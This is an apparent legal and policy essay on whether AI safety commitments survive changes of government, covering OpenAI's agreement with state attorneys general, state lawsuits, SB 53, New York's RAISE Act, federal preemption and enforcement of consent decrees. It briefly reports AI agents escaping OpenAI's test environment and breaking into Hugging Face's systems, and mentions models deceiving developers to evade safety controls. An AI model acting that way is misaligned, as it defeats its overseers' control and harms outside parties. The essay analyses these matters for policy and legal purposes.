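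Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. They could use this power against directors they think take the mission too seriously. That would be difficult now, because if votes follow share ownership and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the others would need about nine in ten of the remaining votes. Removal will become easier if OpenAI issues more shares and the Foundation's percentage shrinks.

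One well-known promise has weak legal protection. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the corporate charter, commits the company to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The MOU requires OpenAI Group to publish this document and describes it as the principles the company will use. But the coalition points out that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind OpenAI Group legally.

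### Who holds the two offices now

Rob Bonta, who negotiated the MOU, won a second full term as California's attorney general on 3 November 2026. He had 63.6% of the vote in an early count (Daily Bruin, *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general*, 2026). His Republican opponent, Michael Gates, had worked briefly in President Trump's Justice Department (Law360, *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Wins 2nd Term Over Michael Gates*).

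Jennings will stay in office too. She easily won the Democratic nomination in September (Bouthier, 2026, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*), and Democrats then kept every statewide office in Delaware (Byrne, 2026, *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races*).

Both new terms last until January 2031. California limits attorneys general to two terms, so Bonta must leave office by then. The promises have not yet been tested by a change of government, and may not be for four years. Everything known about OpenAI's compliance comes from a period when the officials who negotiated the deal were monitoring it.

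### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

The best evidence that the safety committee has real power is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model, and that its requests for more data had held up others. He also said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, calls this encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. A two-month delay would suggest much more influence than a two-day one.

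In September 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to meet its deadline for a second director who serves only the Foundation. On a strict reading, the appointment may not satisfy the MOU, which required a "current" director to move to the Foundation alone, because Christiano was new. But Delaware's version called only for two such directors, and neither attorney general has an obvious reason to object to a safety specialist.

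Christiano joined the safety committee as well. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. California later quoted a warning in exactly the same words in its complaint against OpenAI, attributing it to current and former employees.

Critics think OpenAI has done little more than the deal literally requires. The *OpenAI Report Card* makes this complaint about the board, where nine directors still have duties to both the charity and the company's investors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to oversee OpenAI Group, although the Foundation had hired people to give away money. The safety committee consists of part-time directors who, without staff, probably depend on the company's employees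 to tell them about problems.

The coalition also found that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. OpenAI uses this policy to decide whether a model is safe to release, but because it was out of date, it did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would update the framework and add safeguards, and that it was slowing its training in the meantime.

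Some criticism concerns things the MOU does not cover. For example, the *OpenAI Report Card* objects that OpenAI removed explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The MOU protects the mission as worded in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. New wording in another document may be a bad sign, but it does not necessarily breach the agreement.

The most serious test of OpenAI's promises came in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not realize that its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

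The incident exposed a possible gap in the deal. The most specific power the MOU gives the committee is to halt a model's release, but OpenAI had not released the models involved. The committee also oversees safety in model development, so it may be able to stop a dangerous test or training run. That depends on the 2024 resolution and the contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, neither of which is public. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the attack.

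OpenAI says it has been open about a problem every major developer shares. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

OpenAI kept its promise to appoint a director within a year, which any journalist can check. Its promise that directors would consider only the mission is much more important, but an outsider would need the board's private records to know whether they obeyed it. An attorney general could demand those records, so it matters who holds the office.

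### Ten states go to court

After the Hugging Face incident, California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation rather than relying on the MOU. The office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September, and Bonta sued in November. The MOU did not prevent the suit because one of its paragraphs preserves each side's rights in any other litigation.

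The complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI had promised "timely information about its operations" in the MOU. Pusateri replied that the company had worked constructively with the office and would continue to do so. A judge may have to decide which account is right, but the promise of regular meetings evidently did not get California the information it wanted.

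| Plaintiff | Main claims | Orders sought |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | ChatGPT led young people toward crime and violence | A temporary ban on developing models without third-party guardrails, and on offering ChatGPT to minors |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, October 2026 | OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and endangered children | Changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages; in some cases, limits on self-improving models |
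| California, November 2026 | OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, and its safety assurances were deceptive | Changes to its practices, civil penalties and the surrender of profits |

As of early December 2026, none of the ten cases appears to have had a major ruling. Florida's request names both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360.

The eight states filed separate suits in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Some of the states ask judges to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The suits also seek the deletion of user data and fines of up to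 $50,000 per violation, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026).

OpenAI points to protections it has already built for teenagers, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. These measures could help it argue that an order is unnecessary, although a judge might respond that a company can withdraw voluntary measures at any time.

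*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight states suing OpenAI have Republican attorneys general. Florida's attorney general is also a Republican, while Bonta is a Democrat. Support from both parties helped the FTC's privacy orders survive, and it could do the same for orders against OpenAI. But the parties are asking for somewhat different things. Most of the Republican complaints are about harm to ChatGPT's users, while Bonta's is about harm that OpenAI's models might do to everyone else.

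California's claims could also fail in court. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the public's rights, such as a factory polluting a river, and a judge can order whoever caused it to remove the danger. Courts disagree about how broadly the concept applies. California judges used it to make paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid manufacturer. The deception claim rests on more settled law, but the state would still have to prove the facts.

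### What a judgment would add

The MOU mostly determines who makes safety decisions at OpenAI. A court judgment could require those people to take specific measures, such as having an outside expert check a test environment before OpenAI puts a dangerous model in it. That requirement would be close to Larkspur's audit.

A judgment could also bind the for-profit OpenAI Group directly. The MOU names only the nonprofit Foundation and the attorney general as parties, though many of its terms describe what OpenAI Group will do. California's complaint names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants.

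The fines for disobeying a judgment might be small. California law sets a maximum of $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction against unfair competition, and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. If Larkspur ignored such an order for 90 days, and a court treated that as one continuing violation, it would owe at most $540,000. The judge's contempt powers matter more, because she can also jail a person who refuses to carry out an order and hold them until they comply.

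Under California law, district attorneys and city attorneys can also sue for those penalties when a company breaches a judgment like this. Voters elect most of them separately from the attorney general, so a local prosecutor in San Francisco might act on a breach that a new attorney general preferred to ignore. But only the attorney general can enforce the MOU for the state.

If Bonta and OpenAI settle the lawsuit, they can ask the judge to enter their terms as a judgment and keep the power to enforce them. This requires a pending case, and there was none when they signed the MOU. A settlement could now include the MOU's most important terms, such as the mission-only rule and the committee's power over releases. A later attorney general who wanted to drop those terms would then need a judge's approval as well as OpenAI's signature. This seems the simplest way to make the 2025 promises more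 durable, and it would place little extra burden on OpenAI if it intends to keep them anyway.

### How a state judge could change the order

California's Civil Code lets a judge modify or end a final injunction if the facts behind it have materially changed, if the law behind it has changed, or if doing so would serve "the ends of justice". The first two grounds resemble the federal test in *Rufo*. The third would help a new attorney general and OpenAI if they jointly asked to end an order, because they could argue that the injunction no longer served the public and that the attorney general, as the public's lawyer, agreed.

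A judge with doubts could find some support in another California statute, which forbids an appeals court to cancel a judgment at both sides' request unless there is "no reasonable possibility" of harm to the public or other outsiders. The court must also find that the parties' reasons outweigh the damage to public trust. Trial judges face no such written test, though they could reasonably ask the same questions.

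Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, has asked for a temporary injunction, which is much easier to end than a final judgment. OpenAI could ask the judge to change or dissolve it at any time, and Florida's rules call for a hearing within five days of OpenAI requesting one. The injunction would also end if the state dropped the case. Florida's request is the closest to Larkspur's audit, but the resulting order would be among the least durable unless the state won a final judgment.

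Of the eight other states, Arizona, Idaho, Kansas, Montana and West Virginia have rules similar to the federal one, while Arkansas, Iowa and Nebraska word theirs differently. A new attorney general in any of the eight could settle on lenient terms or drop the suit before judgment, as federal officials did with the police cases in Louisville and Minneapolis.

OpenAI would find it hard to escape these orders because it would need a release from each state. Suppose all ten states won, and in some future year each attorney general had an even chance of being willing to release the company. If those chances were independent, the probability that all ten would be willing is about one in a thousand. One remaining order on ChatGPT's features might not matter much, since OpenAI could offer a different version in that state. An order on how it trains models would be harder to confine to one state,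 because the company trains a model once for users everywhere. OpenAI would surely argue that a judge in Iowa cannot control what it does in other states. That argument would be weaker before a judge in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

However, the chances are not really independent. A national swing against regulation could change who holds several of the offices in one election, and Congress could preempt many of the orders at once. OpenAI could also negotiate a single settlement with all ten states, as Meta did with 29, and the number of officials it had to persuade would then depend on the settlement's terms.

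## Do pledges, executive orders and statutes last longer than settlements?

A government could get the audits of Larkspur, the fictional developer, without suing it. A president could require them by executive order, the company could pledge them, or a legislature could write them into a statute. American officials have tried all three with real developers since 2023, so there is now a short record of how long each one lasted.

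### Biden's 2023 order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and most of this one directed them to study problems or write guidance. But one part bound developers directly. Under a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry, companies had to report any model they trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, describe how they protected it, and share the results of their safety tests.

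President Trump revoked President Biden's AI executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and did not need the agreement of a judge, company or legislature. Arnold & Porter's *The Trump AI Executive Order* (2025) explains that Trump's order, issued the same week, directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and remove whatever conflicted with the new policy of "global AI dominance".

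The reporting duty might have lasted longer as a regulation, because an agency normally has to publish a proposed repeal and consider comments before it can cancel a finished regulation. The Commerce Department proposed one in September 2024 but ran out of time to finish it. Even if it had finished, the new majority in Congress could have cancelled the regulation through a fast procedure for recent regulations, which needs only a simple majority.

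Some products of the order outlived it because later officials found them useful. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on how agencies use AI, but kept each agency's chief AI officer and the extra checks on high-impact uses. California's legislature put the 10^26 threshold into its own law. The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute after Biden's order so that it could test models, and kept it under a new name.

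### What 16 companies promised in 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more had joined by July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their most powerful models before release and to protect model weights from theft. Under their terms, the commitments would last until regulations on the same issues took effect, so Biden's departure did not end them.

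In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies on how well their public disclosures showed that they were keeping these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero, so some of the 11 may have kept their promise. But outsiders could not check, and Larkspur's audits exist to provide that kind of check.

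The study covers a single period, so it cannot show whether companies tried less hard after the election. Anthropic removed the commitments from its website in early 2025. When journalists noticed, the company said it still stood by them.

### Testing agreements that changed hands

In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes the agreements as not legally binding.

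Federal testing continued after the election, even though the partnerships behind it had looked easy to end. Trump's officials renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and renegotiated its partnerships to fit their policies. In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards, or none, so that testers could see what the models could do.

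Both sides probably had reasons to continue. The companies get advice from people with security clearances, and the government gets an early look at technology it considers important for national security. A non-binding agreement like this can survive an election if the new officials want roughly the same thing from it.

A government center can also decline without anyone abolishing it. By November 2026 the US center for AI safety had changed its name again, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). One director had lasted only days and the next a few months. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House would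 soften the center's findings, while others hoped the connection would bring it more money and influence.

The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If Larkspur's audits depended on a similar arrangement, they might continue for years while the public learned nothing about the results.

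### The "morally binding" accord

Trump called the September 2026 accord with leading developers "morally binding". Duball notes that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, when asked who would deal with harmful uses of AI. Companies do not have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026).

It had no deadlines either until 3 December, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline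 for finishing their work.

The deadlines make the pledge easier to check, because in January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. A false answer could be deception under consumer protection law. FTC chairman Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates, so he knows what the companies promised. But a company that hired an auditor in December and dismissed it in March could truthfully announce both decisions and face no penalty.

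The accord could also collapse quickly. A signatory loses little by paying for audits while its main competitors do the same, but once one of them stops, the others have a reason to stop too. Microsoft and Amazon never signed. The next president will have no legal requirement to enforce if the signatories stop the audits, or to repeal if the president dislikes them.

### How a statute can make a company follow its own policy

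California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of a company's safety pledge into a legal duty. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

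The framework has to explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It counts only certain causes, such as a model helping someone make weapons or evading its developer's control. The framework must also cover how the company protects model weights and uses outside assessors.

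But SB 53 does not set a minimum standard for any of this. If Larkspur's framework promises an independent audit before each of its largest training runs, skipping one breaks the law. Larkspur could instead have written that it uses no outside auditors. It could also drop the audits later and start training before telling the public, because the law gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification.

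This is still better than a pledge. The company has to defend the change in public. A materially false statement about whether it follows its framework is a separate violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Larkspur must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face might not qualify as such an incident, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers to get around safety controls.

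SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. In the earlier calculation, Larkspur had to choose between spending $100 million on security systems and paying a penalty every year. If it committed one violation a year and the law lasted forever, the maximum penalties would be worth only $10 million today. Even a very durable law can therefore have penalties too low to give a company a financial reason to comply.

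Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a new attorney general could ignore violations, just as they could stop using OpenAI's memorandum of understanding. But they could not release a company from SB 53 by signing an agreement with that company. Repealing or amending the law takes a majority in both houses of the legislature, which Democrats have controlled since the 1990s, and normally the governor's signature. If voters had passed SB 53 as a ballot initiative, the legislature would need their approval to change it, unless the initiative allowed otherwise.

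SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold. The recommendations aren't binding, so the threshold stays the same until the legislature changes it.

### Laws that changed before they took effect

New York made its RAISE Act much weaker before finalizing it, although the same governor and legislature were in office throughout. The bill lawmakers passed in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it to be closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety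 and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the entire original article.

The final penalties are $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of the original amounts. Companies must publish their safety protocols and report any incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, according to Baker Botts' *The AI Enforcement Seesaw*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If Larkspur broke both states' laws once a year forever, its maximum penalties would be worth about $38 million today, well short of $100 million.

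New York's law may be easier than California's to strengthen or weaken. It gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). That office can respond to new technology without waiting for the legislature. But its leaders will answer to a department that the governor oversees, so a new governor could change how the law works in practice.

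The European Union's AI Act shows that legislators can delay a statute after it becomes law. The Act became law in August 2024, and its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The revised timetable moves the start to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as toys, it moves from August 2027 to August 2028. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission when it proposed both the Act and the delay, so the delay did not require a change of leadership.

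The delay did not affect the Act's duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. These duties began in August 2025 and include assessing and reducing serious risks. The Commission could impose fines from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

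### Can a president override state laws?

Congress can preempt, or displace, a state law by passing a statute, but a president generally cannot do so by executive order unless Congress or the Constitution has already given the executive branch that power.

Trump's order of 11 December 2025 therefore relied mainly on lawsuits and financial pressure. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* sets out the steps needed before the lawsuits could affect a state law:

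1. The Commerce Department identifies a state law and refers it to a new task force at the Justice Department.
2. The Justice Department sues.
3. A judge grants an injunction against the state law.

The attorney general set up the task force in January 2026 with a memo to all Justice Department staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In the order, the administration also threatened to reduce federal broadband funding for states whose AI laws it disliked. That threat could influence a state without a court ruling.

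The first target was Colorado's 2024 law regulating algorithms that help decide matters such as mortgages, university admissions and hiring. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that this was the only state law Trump's order named. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the federal government joined the case later that month. The government's complaint relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department objected that the law exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity.

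Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A compromise bill in the state legislature then removed the mandatory bias audits and moved the start date to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). The lawsuit may have helped weaken the law before any judge ruled on it. But legislators had already postponed the law once, months before Trump's order, so they had doubts of their own.

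SB 53 is harder to challenge because it has nothing to do with discrimination. A challenger would more likely argue that it forces companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated content. California could reply that SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose facts about dangerous products, which courts usually allow. As of early December 2026, there is no known federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

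An administration might get around SB 53 without suing. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If Larkspur signed a federal contract that kept its safety tests secret, it could argue that it no longer had to publish summaries of them. Nothing in SB 53 limits this exception to military or classified work, though a judge might read it narrowly.

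### The bills in Congress

A budget bill included a long ban on enforcing state AI regulations until July 2025, when senators voted 99–1 to remove it. Later proposals offered federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state ones.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws on how companies develop models, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general would have shared enforcement with the U.S. attorney general and could have seen confidential information from audits. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says this was so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

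That design deals with non-enforcement better than SB 53, because an attorney general in another state could act if the federal one would not. It would also cover Larkspur's competitors, but safety rules across the country would then depend on one statute, which a later Congress could repeal. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

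The two sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require safety frameworks and independent assessments, but it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement on Capitol Releases. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

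None of these proposals is known to have become law as of early December 2026, and any that has not passed will expire when the new Democratic-controlled Congress meets in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible but does not expect the midterms to end the patchwork of state laws. Trump, who according to Duball still opposed federal legislation in September, could veto a bill.

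### What would preemption do to a settlement already in force?

Suppose a California judgment requires Larkspur to pass its audits, and Congress then forbids states to regulate how companies develop AI models. Larkspur would normally have to obey the judgment until a judge changed it. It would ask the state court to do so because of the new law, and California could oppose the request. Federal trial courts generally cannot overturn state judgments, so the dispute would go through California's courts and perhaps on to the US Supreme Court. Meanwhile, the audits could continue for years unless a judge suspended them.

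Penalties that Larkspur had already paid would almost certainly stay paid. Its future duties would be much less secure. The owners of the Ohio River bridge benefited from this weaker protection when Congress declared their bridge lawful. The Constitution prohibits states, but not Congress, from impairing contracts. If Congress clearly stated that it was ending state settlements with AI developers, it would probably succeed.

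A statute is a harder case if it mentions state "laws" or "regulations" but not settlements. Congress had barred states from enforcing laws related to airline services, but in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court let travelers sue the airline for breach of contract after it changed its frequent-flyer program. The Court reasoned that a state does not impose its own rule when it enforces a company's promise. By that logic, Larkspur's promise to a state might survive such a statute even if an identical state regulation did not.

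Larkspur would reply that it made its promise under threat of a state lawsuit, unlike an airline making promises to travelers. It could cite *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013), about a port that made trucking companies sign agreements on parking and signs. The Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law preempted those terms, even though they were in a contract, because the port backed them with criminal penalties and was acting as a regulator. A safety settlement falls between the airline and port cases, because the company agrees to it but the official is using a power that no private party has.

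Whether a judgment lasts also depends on the legal claim behind it. Congress had preempted state rules on cigarette advertising that were based on smoking and health, but in *Altria Group v. Good* (2008) the Supreme Court let smokers sue under a state deception law because the general duty not to deceive was not based on smoking and health. In *Wolens*, the Court rejected the travelers' claims under a consumer fraud law because Congress had used broader wording to preempt state rules on airlines. The wording of an AI bill could therefore decide whether California's deception claim against OpenAI supports a lasting order.

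The table applies these cases to a federal statute that preempts state rules on developing AI models and says nothing about settlements.

| State obligation | Likely effect | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Their main safety duties stop applying | Whether protections for whistleblowers would survive |
| A temporary injunction on developing models, such as Florida wants | It probably ends | Whether a claim under general consumer law could save it |
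| A final judgment against deception | The ban on false safety claims probably survives | Whether a judge could still require audits as a remedy |
| OpenAI's memorandum of understanding | Its terms on who makes decisions probably survive | Whether a promise to an official who could have blocked the deal counts as regulation |
| The safety rule in OpenAI's corporate charter | It survives unless OpenAI changes it | Whether a state could still sue to enforce it |
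| Penalties already paid | They stay paid | Very little |

California would have a better case for the memorandum than for most safety settlements, because it negotiated the memorandum under charity law, which is much older than AI and applies to every charity in the state. OpenAI could still object to particular terms, such as the safety committee's power to halt a release, because they directly affect how the company develops and releases models.

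A three-year preemption would also raise the question of whether the judge should end the audits or only suspend them. If she ended them, the state would have to bring a new case after the three years. If she suspended them, they could resume automatically, but with less time left to run unless she extended the judgment. California should therefore ask for a suspension even if it expects to lose on preemption.

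The Supreme Court has also limited how Congress can preempt state law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. A bill that set federal safety rules for developers would easily meet this requirement. A ban on state AI laws with no federal rules for companies would be easier to challenge, although a court could uphold it by reading it as giving companies a right to be free of state regulation.

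A settlement could prepare for all this by describing the audits as Larkspur's own contractual promises and letting the state revive its original claims if federal law ended the audits. The revival clause would help less if Congress had preempted those claims too. Congress could remove most of the doubt with one sentence, as it did in the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation. That law states that it does not affect pending lawsuits or "any agreement, consent decree, or contract of any kind".

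## What keeps an order alive when the government stops enforcing it?

A consent decree can remain in force after the officials who wanted it have left and still achieve nothing. If a new administration dislikes the audits that the decree requires of Larkspur, the fictional developer, it can leave the requirement in place and do nothing when the company skips an audit. Anyone who objects has to make the government act or find someone else who can enforce the decree.

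### Why courts rarely order the government to act

In the early 1980s, prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued. According to the summary in U.S. Reports, the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Courts can review such a decision if Congress has limited the agency's discretion and provided standards for judging how the agency used it.

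The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* explains two of the Court's reasons. When an agency acts against someone, a judge can at least check whether it exceeded its legal powers, but she has much less to check when the agency doesn't act. Inaction also resembles a prosecutor's decision not to seek an indictment, which courts have long left to the executive branch.

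Courts presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, but Congress can overcome that presumption by requiring enforcement. A law on union elections said that the labor secretary "shall" sue if he found probable cause to believe that someone had broken the rules, and in 1975 the Supreme Court let a defeated candidate challenge his refusal to sue. Congress could write the same duty into an AI statute, but the FTC Act lets the agency decide whether to act.

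The Court also left open whether judges could step in if an agency's policy was so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. An announcement that the Justice Department would ignore every AI decree might qualify, so officials who want to protect Larkspur would be safer not announcing a policy.

Even a long delay may not be enough for a court to order an agency to act. In 1977 the FDA proposed withdrawing its approval of some antibiotics in animal feed, but it never held hearings on the proposal, and in 2014 an appeals court ruled that it did not have to. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, notes that the Supreme Court has never given complete guidelines for reviewing agency inaction.

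States have no general right to demand more enforcement. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Texas and Louisiana lacked standing to challenge federal guidelines that they thought led to too few immigration arrests. But Dowd points out in *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)* that people with standing can still sue on their own claims when the government does not enforce the law.

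### Can anyone else enforce the decree?

A remark by the Supreme Court in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) suggests that members of the public cannot enforce Larkspur's audits, even though the audits protect them. An antitrust decree had required a trading-stamp company to offer shares to shops that used its stamps, and one shop later sued over the offer. The Court said that people who are not parties to a consent decree cannot enforce it, even if the parties intended to benefit them. The Court decided the case on securities law, so the outcome did not depend on this remark.

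Rule 71 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure seems to conflict with the *Blue Chip* remark. Under the rule, when an order grants relief for someone who is not a party, that person enforces it by the same procedure as a party would. Appeals courts have handled this conflict differently, as a federal trial court explained in *Crum v. Alabama* (2003). The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, has applied the remark broadly. The Eleventh Circuit, which includes Florida, has suggested that outsiders might use Rule 71 if a decree is in their favor. The D.C. Circuit let intended beneficiaries enforce a decree in *Beckett v. Air Line Pilots Association*, a dispute over money that a pilots' union had kept.

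Outsiders have a harder time enforcing a decree when the government is the plaintiff, because judges assume that it acts for the public as a whole and does not mean to give particular people a right to sue. In *SEC v. Lomax*, investors complained that the brokerage Prudential had made improperly low offers under a decree that the Securities and Exchange Commission had obtained. A trial judge refused to let them join the case, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 1998, reasoning that outsiders can enforce a government decree only if it explicitly allows them to.

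A decree's wording can also prevent outsiders from enforcing it. In *United States v. FMC Corp*, a decree required a chemical company to apply for permits from the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes, whose reservation includes the site of its Idaho plant, but also stated that it created no rights for anyone who was not a party. When the tribes tried to enforce the permit requirement, the Ninth Circuit held in 2008 that they could not. Larkspur's lawyers would ask for a similar paragraph, and a government in a hurry to settle might not notice that it was giving up enforcement by outsiders.

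The decree could instead name outsiders who may enforce it. They would still have to show a federal judge that a violation had injured them or soon would, which is difficult for an advocacy group worried about stolen models. Hospitals or banks that store confidential data on Larkspur's systems would have a better chance, since weak security exposes their data. Even people who cannot enforce the decree may be able to use a violation as evidence when they sue under another law.

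### Adding another plaintiff

A simpler approach is for a state to join the case as a plaintiff from the start. The state can then ask the judge to punish a breach even if the federal government does not. Some of the states that sued Microsoft got the oversight of the company extended over federal opposition. But a state needs its own legal claim, and its next attorney general may be no more interested in enforcing the order than the new administration is.

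A small attorney general's office may also be unable to afford years of technical disputes with an AI developer. The tobacco industry's 1998 settlement with the states addressed this problem in advance by providing more than $50 million to oversee compliance through the National Association of Attorneys General (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Designing Technology Remedies*).

An outsider can also ask to intervene in the case under Rule 24. The judge must agree if the request is timely, the case could harm one of the outsider's interests, and no existing party adequately represents that interest. The judge may also agree if the outsider's claim shares a legal or factual question with the case. Judges usually presume that the government adequately represents the public, but that is harder to believe once new officials have stopped enforcing a decree.

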